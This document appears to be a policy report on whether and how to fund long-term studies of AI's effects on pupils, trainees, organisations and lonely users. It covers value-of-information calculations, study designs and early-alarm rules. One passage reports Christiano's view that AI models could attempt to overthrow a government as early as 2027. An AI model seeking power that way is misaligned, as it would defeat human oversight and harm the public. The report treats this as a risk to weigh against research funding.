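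A long study can still be worth funding, especially if researchers report results along the way and someone is prepared to act on them. It is harder to justify if they report only once, after ten years.

### What a result is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a study's result rather than without it. Health economists estimate it to help decide which clinical studies to run and how to design them, as *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* explains. A simple version is

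$$V = p\,B\,s - C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the result changes a decision, $B$ is the benefit of making the better decision today, $s$ is the share of the harm that is still avoidable when the result arrives, and $C$ is the cost of the study.

In a hypothetical country, pupils can use AI freely for homework. This has a 50% chance of weakening their skills, which would cost the country £100 million a year for 20 years. Stricter rules today would prevent all the harm, so $B$ is £2 billion. If there is harm, a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, and there is a 50% chance that the government then changes the rules. So $p$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 20%.

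After ten years, half of the harm has already happened. Suppose schools also depend on AI so much by then that stricter rules would prevent only half of the rest, so $s$ is 25%. If the study costs £40 million, its value in millions of pounds is

$$0.2 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.25 - 40 = 60.$$

In *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient*, the health economists Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan make a similar adjustment for medical trials. They leave out patients treated before the results arrive, because the trial comes too late to help them. A ten-year study would likewise come too late for pupils who leave school before 2037.

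Now suppose the researchers report every two years, which raises the cost to £50 million. The overall chance of changing the rules is still 20%, but the change could come earlier, when more of the harm can still be avoided.

| Report after | Chance that it changes the rules | Harm still avoidable | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 81% | £32m |
| 4 years | 3% | 64% | £38m |
| 6 years | 4% | 49% | £39m |
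| 8 years | 5% | 36% | £36m |
| 10 years | 6% | 25% | £30m |
| All five reports | 20% | – | £176m |

The study with early reports is worth £126 million after costs, about twice as much as the one that reports only at the end. But slow effects are hard to detect after only two years, and officials might take an early null result as proof that AI is safe. If that halved the overall chance of changing the rules, the study would be worth only £38 million. Researchers can reduce this danger by stating in each report how large an effect they could have missed.

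Whether either study is worthwhile depends most on $B$, the benefit of a better decision, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. If $B$ were £200 million, both studies would lose about £30 million. If it were £20 billion, both would be worth many times their cost. Funders can't change $B$, but they can choose how often researchers report and try to raise $p$, the chance that the government acts. For example, the education ministry could promise in advance to review its rules if pupils' unassisted scores fell by a certain amount. If that raised $p$ from 50% to 75%, the ten-year study would be worth another £50 million, for almost no extra money.

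Changing the rules also takes legal authority, administrative capacity and political support, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. Officials who lack any of these may be unable to act on even a perfect study.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British researcher David Collingridge wrote that while a technology is new and easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the formula, $p$ is small at first and $s$ is small later.

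Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring choices with low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor technologies after they become entrenched. For example, a school that rents AI software by the year and keeps teachers who can mark handwritten essays could change course within months, unlike one that has signed a ten-year contract and let those teachers go. Keeping such options open costs little and makes any later finding more useful.

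Forecasts can also speed up entrenchment. Collingridge described how energy planners expected demand to grow and expanded supply as a precaution. Consumers then used more energy because more was available, which seemed to confirm the forecast. The same could happen if education ministries put AI in every classroom because they expect every job to require it. Employers would then find that every applicant relied on AI, and might design jobs around it.

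### The call for a five-year pause

Some campaigners think schools should act without waiting for long-term evidence. *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 250 organisations and experts called in April 2026 for a five-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils in American and Canadian schools. Emily Cherkin, who helped write their statement, compares AI in schools to a hospital giving children an untested drug. Another campaigner, Leonie Haimson, says it took more than ten years to get phones banned from schools.

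Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) describes the long-term effects on children's development as a mystery. It says long-term research is needed on how chatbots affect children's social skills, but appeals to the precautionary principle in the meantime.

That principle has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, stated in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form is that nobody may use a technology until its makers prove it harmless.

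The weak form can justify a pause before any study has results. In the invented country, unrestricted use of AI has an even chance of costing £100 million a year. Suppose that it otherwise benefits pupils by £60 million a year. A pause then prevents £50 million of expected harm a year and gives up £30 million of expected benefit, so it is worthwhile on average. But there is still an even chance that the pause costs pupils £60 million a year and prevents no harm, so a study would help the government decide whether to end it.

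Fairplay leans towards the strong form, since it wants products to "demonstrate absolute safety" before schools use them. No study could show that, so the pause might never end. Fairplay also overstates the evidence of harm. It claims that pupils who study with chatbots do worse in tests even when the chatbot is set not to give answers, but in the Turkish school trial, pupils whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as those without AI.

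A pause has drawbacks and limits too. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for pupils who have special needs or are learning English. Bans are hard to enforce, partly because Google's Gemini can appear when pupils search on school laptops. Pupils can also still use chatbots at home.

Governments can restrict AI and study it at the same time. *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) compares three ways to handle a new treatment: adopt it without a trial, delay it until a trial is finished, or adopt it and run a trial anyway. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better than adopting without a trial whenever the information is worth more than the trial's cost plus the benefits patients miss. If adoption is reversible, adopting and running a trial can be the best option. This option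 becomes less attractive as reversal gets more expensive, because reversal is then worthwhile in fewer cases and brings a smaller gain in those cases.

The case for delaying AI use is strongest for young children, who may find it hard to make up for missed practice. It is weaker for adults who already have the skills and can stop using a tool. New York's policy roughly fits this pattern, since it allows high school students some uses of AI that it denies to younger pupils. If the city later lifted its restrictions in randomly chosen schools first, the pause would also produce good evidence.

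### What if transformative AI arrives first?

A ten-year study might report too late to matter if AI transforms society first. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects "minimal AGI" soon, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. In September 2026 he was comfortable with a 50% chance of it by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

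The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI, as he uses the term, would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. A study that began in 2027 and reported only in 2037 would publish its results after that whole period had passed.

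Such forecasts change quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years. Planning a study around any single date would be unwise.

AGI could also exist for years before it transforms how people live. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also say that adapting to advanced AI will require evidence about its effects, and plan to measure specific benefits and harms. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, expects transformative economic and social effects to take decades. If this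 is right, most of the decisions a ten-year study could inform will still have to be made in 2037.

Researchers who expect much faster progress also see people as a bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but that people's thinking and learning would be hard to speed up. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If decisions became that rushed, it would matter even more whether people could still judge AI's advice. But this mainly supports protecting people's judgement now, since the results of a long study could come too late to help.

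The formula can take early transformation into account. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that, seven years into the study, AI transforms schools so thoroughly that the homework rules no longer matter. In that case, the study that reports after ten years is worth nothing before costs. The study that reports every two years is still worth £19 million, because its first three reports can prevent some harm before then. The values before costs, in millions of pounds, are

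$$100(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad 176(1-q) + 19q.$$

The first study is worth its £40 million if $q$ is below 60%, and the second is worth its £50 million if $q$ is below about 80%. The funder could also stop paying once the question became irrelevant, which would raise both limits slightly. So someone who thinks early transformation is more likely than not could still support a study with frequent reports, if they roughly agree with the other numbers.

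Less dramatic changes in AI can also make findings obsolete. A result about the chatbots of 2027 may be of little use for understanding the agents of 2037. If only half of a finding's value carried over to new products, the ten-year study would be worth £10 million after costs instead of £60 million. Findings about people should last longer. For example, how fast programmers forget skills they no longer practise probably depends little on which product does the work.

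The 20 years of harm in the example are also arbitrary. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) criticise medical researchers for choosing such periods with little justification, and recommend modelling the expected changes explicitly. For AI, funders could do this by estimating how likely each finding is to remain relevant after two, four or ten years.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Money for a long study could go to preventing catastrophes instead. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. He thinks that AI models could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. He wants immediate action, including better security and international coordination.

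Even a tiny reduction in such a risk could be worth more than the study. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If £50 million spent on prevention lowered its probability by one in 100,000, the benefit would be £1 billion, compared with £176 million for the study. If it lowered the probability by one in a million, the benefit would be £100 million, and the study would be the better choice. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so the comparison depends heavily on judgement.

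A donor who shares Christiano's view and can give to anything should probably fund prevention first. But many funders and researchers don't have that choice. An education charity may have to spend its money on pupils, and an epidemiologist who runs cohort studies may have little to contribute to computer security. The two aims also overlap, because people who can still check AI's work are more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

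### Who could pay for ten years?

Governments can keep a study going for generations, as the American government did with the Framingham Heart Study, but their priorities often change after an election. Foundations can decide faster and take more risks, though many prefer to fund a few years at a time.

A long study that depends on short grants may never finish. If it needs a new grant every three years and has an 80% chance of getting each one, its chance of lasting ten years is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. If it reports only at the end, the risk of losing funding cuts its expected value, before costs, by about half. Reporting every two years reduces that loss to about a quarter, because the early reports come out before most of the renewals.

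Large cohort studies have also failed at an early stage. The American National Children's Study planned to follow 100,000 children from before birth to age 21. The National Institutes of Health closed it in 2014, after spending more than $1 billion, when only a pilot was under way. Britain's Life Study aimed to enrol 80,000 babies, but its funders stopped it in 2015 after it recruited only a few hundred families. An AI study that enrolled a few thousand people in its first year would at least have a usable baseline if its funding ended early.

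A foundation could avoid the renewals by putting the whole sum into a trust at the start. To pay out £5 million a year for ten years, the trust would need about £43 million if its investments earned 3% a year after inflation. The trustees could still stop the study if it was going badly, but a change in the foundation's priorities would not end it.

A levy could make AI companies pay without letting them choose the research. Britain has required gambling companies to pay one since 2025, and a fifth of the money goes to research. If AI companies earned £10 billion a year in a country, a levy of 0.1% would raise £10 million a year, enough for two such studies. A parliament could still abolish the levy, and the companies would have good reason to lobby for that.

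Independent funding doesn't guarantee good research either. Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few experts. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Whoever distributes a levy could reduce this risk by funding at least two independent teams and requiring them to share their data.

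### Adding questions to an existing panel

Funders can spend far less by adding questions to an existing panel study than by starting a new one. Suppose a study interviews 10,000 people for 40 minutes each year, at £100 per interview. At the same rate, five more minutes about AI would add £12.50 per interview, or £1.25 million over ten years. Recruiting a new panel of the same size at £100 per person and interviewing its members every year for ten years would cost about £11 million, and researchers would have no data on them from before the study began.

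At £1.25 million, the questions would be worth adding even if they were only a hundredth as likely as the £50 million study to change the homework rules. But panels have limited room in their questionnaires, and people asked too many questions may drop out. Researchers could also invite 2,000 panel members to a supervised test every two years to measure how well they write or reason without AI. At £100 per test, five rounds would cost £1 million.

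A new cohort is worth the extra money when existing panels include too few of the people researchers need to study, such as children who have not yet used AI, or when researchers need to assign people to use AI in different ways. It can cost less per person than ABCD, since most questions about AI's effects don't require brain scans.

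## Which studies should begin first?

Funders can afford to add a few questions to existing panels for almost every effect of AI. New cohorts cost far more, so funders have to decide which to start first. The strongest candidates are studies of trainees, young children and organisations, because AI use is spreading quickly in all three groups and later researchers would find it very hard to work out what these groups were like before it spread.

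A small but even more urgent job is making sure that a new American study of 17,000 teenagers asks about their AI use. Interviews start in autumn 2027, and the study's designers are already working on the questionnaire. If they leave out AI, nobody will know how these teenagers used it when the study began.

### What would be lost by waiting?

An important question isn't always an urgent one to study. AI's effect on wages may matter more to most people than its effect on how well they write. But governments will keep the wage records from 2027 anyway, and nobody will keep handwritten essays unless a study collects them. Five questions help to show how much a delay would cost:

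1. How soon will people with little exposure to AI become too rare to study?
2. How long does the effect take to appear? (The slower it is, the later any result will come.)
3. How hard is the effect to reverse?
4. Would a finding change somebody's decision?
5. How much would the study cost?

The table shows scores for six possible studies on each question, from 1 to 3, where 3 is the strongest reason to begin now. The scores are judgements made for this report, not published ratings.

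| Study | Unexposed people becoming rare | Slow effect | Hard to reverse | Could change a decision | Low cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Young children | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Organisations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| People starting careers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Users of companion AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Older adults | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

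Studying trainees costs relatively little because their courses already test them, and the results could inform decisions because licensing bodies can change how doctors and pilots train. Studies of older adults come last, mainly because they are less urgent while most people over 65 still don't use chatbots.

The scores for reversal are the least certain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats irreversible cognitive decline caused by AI as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Companion AI gets the lowest score because ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely within two weeks of giving up AI. Organisations get the highest because they might need years to train staff who can do the work again.

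Adding up the scores treats the five questions as equally important, which they may not be. If cost doesn't matter, young children move into first place with 11 points, ahead of trainees and organisations with 10 each. If the first question counts double, the order stays the same. So the order of the top three is uncertain, but all three stay ahead of the others in both cases.

Published research agendas partly match this ranking. At the World Health Organization's request, La Sala, Bailey and colleagues (*Digital Environments and Youth Mental Health*, 2026) asked a panel of experts and a panel of 16- to 20-year-olds to rate 123 research topics. Both panels gave high priority to children, long-term effects, and chatbots that act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. But the panels agreed on 46 high-priority topics, too many to fund at once, and nearly all the experts were based in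 rich countries.

Hopelab's *SPARK*, a research agenda on teenagers and AI, would probably put companion AI higher. It found that 60% to 70% of studies on teenagers' use of generative AI focus on education, while fewer than 15% examine companionship, social development or mental health. The researchers surveyed for *SPARK* chose priorities by how much harm each use of AI could do, which is reasonable but doesn't account for how much a study loses by starting late. *SPARK* also calls for limits on how human-like companion chatbots may seem, without waiting for long studies.

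Each of these agendas covers only its own field, so neither compares teenagers' friendships with, say, a hospital's ability to manage without AI. Both call for better shared measures. According to Hopelab's *We still have time*, researchers can't combine their findings because they use different definitions and tools. Children and Screens' *Advancing the Agenda at Media And Minds* (2025) asks for standardised measures and longitudinal studies.

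This table outlines how the six studies could work.

| Study | People to enrol | Comparison group | Length | First report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | New doctors, programmers and pilots in their first month | Trainees on the same course who do half their practice without AI | 10 years | After 1 year |
| Young children | Children aged 5 to 7 who have never used a chatbot | Children whose schools introduce AI later | Until age 18 | After 2 years |
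| Organisations | Hospitals, public offices and companies | Similar organisations that delegate less, or later | 10 years | After 1 year |
| People starting careers | Americans aged 11 to 16 at the end of 2026 | Light users with similar early test scores and families | 20 years | After 2 rounds of interviews |
| Users of companion AI | Daily users aged 13 and over | Light users and non-users who were equally lonely at the start | 5 years | After 1 year |
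| Older adults | Members of existing studies of ageing | Non-users whose memory was changing at the same rate before ChatGPT | 10 years | After 4 years |

### Trainees in medicine, programming and aviation

Short trials have shown that people often learn less when AI does the work. A long study could show whether trainees catch up later. Researchers would test trainees in their first month, then randomly assign some on each course to do half their practice without AI. New doctors would do this practice on simulated cases and old scans, so no patient would go without AI's help.

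The three professions are at different stages of AI adoption. Many programming students already rely on AI, so a study of them would have the weakest baseline. Student pilots may use it to study or plan flights, but they still learn to fly by hand. Most jobs still have both users and non-users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most American occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

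Researchers should record what trainees do with AI as well as how often they use it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) suggests tracking whether people still define the problem themselves, whether they make fewer first attempts of their own, and whether they check more of the AI's work. It also recommends short tests without AI.

Medicine and aviation already have suitable tests. Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between stations and perform tasks such as taking a medical history from an actor. Pilots take regular checks in simulators. Researchers could add to these checks the tasks that experienced pilots found hard without automation, such as tracking their position without a map display. Programming has no comparable standard test. A fixed set of debugging problems would be a good start, because the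 largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was in debugging.

One year may be long enough for a useful first report. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI use raised productivity at first, while expertise gradually eroded. Trainees could be affected differently because they are still developing their expertise.

### Young children

A staggered rollout, in which schools introduce AI in a random order, would suit this study. Researchers would need to enrol children at about age five to find many who have never used a chatbot.

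Researchers should measure AI use at several ages. SciTechDaily's *Screen Time at Ages 1 and 6 Linked to Lasting Learning* describes a study in which parents of 502 children in Singapore reported the children's screen viewing at six ages. More viewing at ages one and six was linked to lower school performance at nine and weaker working memory at ten and a half. Viewing at two and three showed no significant link. A study that asked only about age two would have missed this pattern. However, chance could have produced part of it, because the study compared six ages.

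By contrast, *Long-term study links childhood screen time to slightly better cognitive skills* (Dolan, 2026) reports that children who spent more time on screens did slightly better on cognitive tests as teenagers. Neither study assigned screen time at random, so differences between families could explain both results. Measuring total screen time also treats an hour of cartoons the same as an hour of reading. Researchers studying AI use should at least distinguish between asking for an answer, asking for an explanation and chatting for company.

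Researchers could measure attention and working memory with the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for each age. They would also need handwritten stories, a reading test and a hard puzzle that shows how soon a child gives up. To study friendships, they could ask every child in a class whom they play with, rather than rely on parents' impressions.

### Organisations

Governments already collect some of the data that a study of organisations would need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and now asks whether they use generative AI, how they use it and whether it is changing how many people they employ. Researchers can link the answers to employment records over time. The economic policy group EIG (2026) recommends linking firms' AI use to data on employers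 and their workers.

Researchers studying delegation would also have to ask who makes particular decisions. A benefits office could report each year whether AI only advises staff, decides cases while staff check a sample, or does something in between. Researchers should ask staff the same questions as managers. ITIF's *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* warns that company data alone may greatly understate AI use, because many employees use public tools before their employer introduces any.

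A yearly drill could measure whether an organisation can manage without AI, which no validated scale does. On a randomly chosen day, staff would decide 50 old cases with the AI switched off. Researchers would record how many cases the staff finish, how many they get right and how many staff can take part. On another day, researchers could plant errors in the AI's proposals and count how many of those errors the staff catch. Old cases are safer than live ones because a mistake would affect nobody.

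Managers could use the results of the first drill straight away. If it showed that only 3 of an office's 25 staff could decide a claim alone, the office could start training others. Because of the legal risk to organisations, researchers would have to promise to publish only combined results.

### People starting their careers

The new study of American teenagers is the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 2027, or NLSY27. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Privacy Impact Assessment for BLS NLSY27 System* (2026), the survey will interview about 17,000 young people and their parents, and will include tests of cognitive ability. Earlier cohorts began in 1979 and 1997, so researchers can compare young people of the same age before and after the spread of AI.

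In June 2026, FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposed nine AI questions for the NLSY27. They cover whether and how often people use generative AI, what their school or employer thinks of it, and how they expect it to affect their job prospects. The think tank urged the Bureau to add them before the first round. They are good questions, but they leave out when people started using AI and which tasks they hand over to it, which two more questions could cover.

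Wage records would show what happens to people who stop answering surveys. Nearly all American employers already report each worker's pay to state agencies every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. FAI wants those states to start asking for it. Researchers could then see whether someone who trained as a programmer found work as one. However, the Bureau says it will collect Social Security numbers only to help it find participants again. Authorised researchers may link the survey to other data, but linking it to tax records would probably need separate permission.

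This study will be slow, since the youngest participants won't turn 20 until about 2035. It also leaves out people who are looking for their first job now. Linking university records to employment records, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did in Canada, would cover many of them.

The American Time Use Survey could show how well simple questions measure AI use. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* reports that the survey is due to ask about AI for two years from January 2027. Participants describe everything they did over 24 hours. If those who say they use AI "daily" often describe a day without it, researchers will know to treat such answers with caution.

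### Users of companion AI and older adults

There are still plenty of non-users to compare with companion users. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are companion users. Young people may be changing faster. In a RAND survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), the share of 12- to 21-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. That share would reach half in about five years if it kept rising by six points a year, or in about two and a half years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

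Most of those young people had told nobody about it, so researchers should ask young people directly about chatbot use rather than rely on parents to report it. They should also record which app each person uses, because some apps encourage romance and others don't. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes research in which 41% of the leading AI apps young people used were marketed as companions.

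Loneliness already has good measures:

- The UCLA Loneliness Scale has a 20-item version and a three-item version that fits into almost any survey.
- The De Jong Gierveld scale separates missing a close relationship from missing a wider circle of friends. A chatbot might ease one and not the other.
- The Lubben Social Network Scale asks how many relatives and friends people see and could ask for help. It would show whether a chatbot was replacing human contact even if the user didn't feel lonely.

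Attachment to chatbots has no equally settled measure. Questionnaires about attachment to people may not work for chatbots, which never leave or get annoyed. The ChatGPT scale that Suh and colleagues adapted counts seeking comfort from AI as a symptom in itself. Until there is a better scale, researchers could ask users how upset they would be to lose the chatbot, then check their answers by offering to pay them to stop using it for two weeks.

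Even if users and non-users are equally lonely at the start, loneliness may be rising in one group and falling in the other. Researchers should therefore match people on how their loneliness has changed as well as its current level, which requires at least two surveys before heavy use begins.

Such records already exist for older adults. The US Health and Retirement Study and the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing have tested people's memory every two years since long before ChatGPT. In one common test, people hear ten words and try to recall them immediately and again a few minutes later. Both studies also measure loneliness. Adding a few questions about AI use would show whether people's memory starts to decline faster or more slowly after they begin using it. Decline might slow because conversation and reminders could help. The earlier scores matter because people with failing memories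 may turn to AI for help, which could make AI look harmful.

### Growth charts for thinking

Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes broader monitoring, which would track children's thinking much as doctors track their growth. American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977. A child who falls behind isn't necessarily ill, but the doctor has a reason to look further. Brookings uses "cognitive stunting" to mean that children miss out on learning skills.

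The proposal asks the US Congress to investigate how this could work. Brookings mentions the NIH Toolbox, which covers people from 7 to over 85 and has a companion version for ages 3 to 6. Brookings leaves open whether existing tests would detect the problem, who would collect the data, and who would act on a bad result.

Updated test norms can hide a decline that affects all children. If all children's scores fell by 0.3 standard deviations over ten years and the test's publisher then updated the norms, the average child would again be at the 50th percentile. To detect the decline, researchers would have to keep comparing children with norms from before AI use became common.

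A low score also doesn't show its cause, which might be poor sleep, a bad school or an undiagnosed illness. And thinking is harder to measure than height. A child could remember lists well and still be unable to write a convincing argument, the task AI is more likely to do for her.

Individual scores would be particularly hard to interpret. Exemplars in Global Health's *Defining Child Stunting* explains that a child counts as stunted if her height is more than two standard deviations below the median for her age. Children just above and below this cutoff face similar risks, so it is more useful for judging the health of a population than of one child. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of children fall below such a cutoff. If AI lowered every child's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the share would rise to 3.6%, but no doctor could tell which children had fallen below the cutoff because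 of AI.

Researchers would also need far fewer children if they compared average scores instead of counting the children below a cutoff score. Detecting that difference of 0.2 reliably would take about 400 children per group with averages and about 2,600 with counts.

The word "stunting" is also a problem because physical stunting is largely irreversible, and a child or parent who hears the word may assume that stunted thinking is too. There is no good evidence for that. Growth charts for thinking would be worth having for whole school districts, with fixed norms and a record of how the children use AI, but they would be a poor way to label individual children.

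### How a study can raise the alarm early

Monitoring is useful only if someone decides in advance what would count as evidence of harm. In medical trials, an independent board often examines the results while the trial is still running. In 2002, such a board recommended stopping an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women because the rate of breast cancer had crossed a threshold the researchers had chosen beforehand. The trial had run for about five years of a planned eight and a half.

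Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If researchers test for an effect once at the conventional 5% level, chance alone will produce an alarm 5% of the time. If they do so five times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Yearly results from the same people are related, so the true chance of a false alarm is lower, but still above 5%. A simple solution is to divide the 5% among the checks. With five checks at the 1% level, the total chance of a false alarm can't exceed 5%, however closely the results are related. Researchers can also save more of the 5% for later years, when a slow effect is larger.

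Consider the study of trainees, with 500 who use AI freely and 500 who do half their practice without it. Everyone takes a test without AI once a year for five years. The alarm goes off if the difference between the groups' average scores would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With scores in standard deviations, the difference has to be at least

$$2.58 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.16.$$

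A difference of that size would put the average trainee in the weaker group at about the 44th percentile of the other group. Suppose that free use of AI leaves trainees further behind by 0.06 standard deviations each year.

| Year | True difference | Chance that this year's test raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 98% |

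Yearly checks would probably detect the difference by the third year. A single test at the 5% level in the fifth year would be almost certain to detect it, so checking yearly loses very little statistical power and could give an answer two years sooner. But finding no difference in the first year would be almost no evidence that there isn't one, and the board should say so.

Before starting the study, the researchers would publish the test, the threshold and the dates of the checks. The board might include a statistician, an experienced trainer and a former trainee, none of them paid by AI companies. La Sala and colleagues' two panels also wanted research to be independent of industry. If the results crossed the threshold, the board would have a month to look for simpler explanations, such as a marking error or weaker trainees dropping out of one group. Within three months, the trainees would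 take a different version of the test.

If the gap was still there, the licensing body would require all trainees to do half their practice without AI, as it had agreed at the start. This requirement is inexpensive and easy to undo, so a 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable. Banning AI from training altogether would do more damage if the alarm was false, so it should depend on a second study. The same threshold should apply to benefits. If trainees who used AI freely scored 0.16 higher, the others should be allowed to use it freely too.

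An alarm should lead to a different response if the study didn't assign AI use at random. If heavy users of companion AI became lonelier than similar light users, the cause might be something the researchers hadn't measured. The agreed response could be to start a randomised trial within six months, using money already set aside, and to warn users in the meantime.
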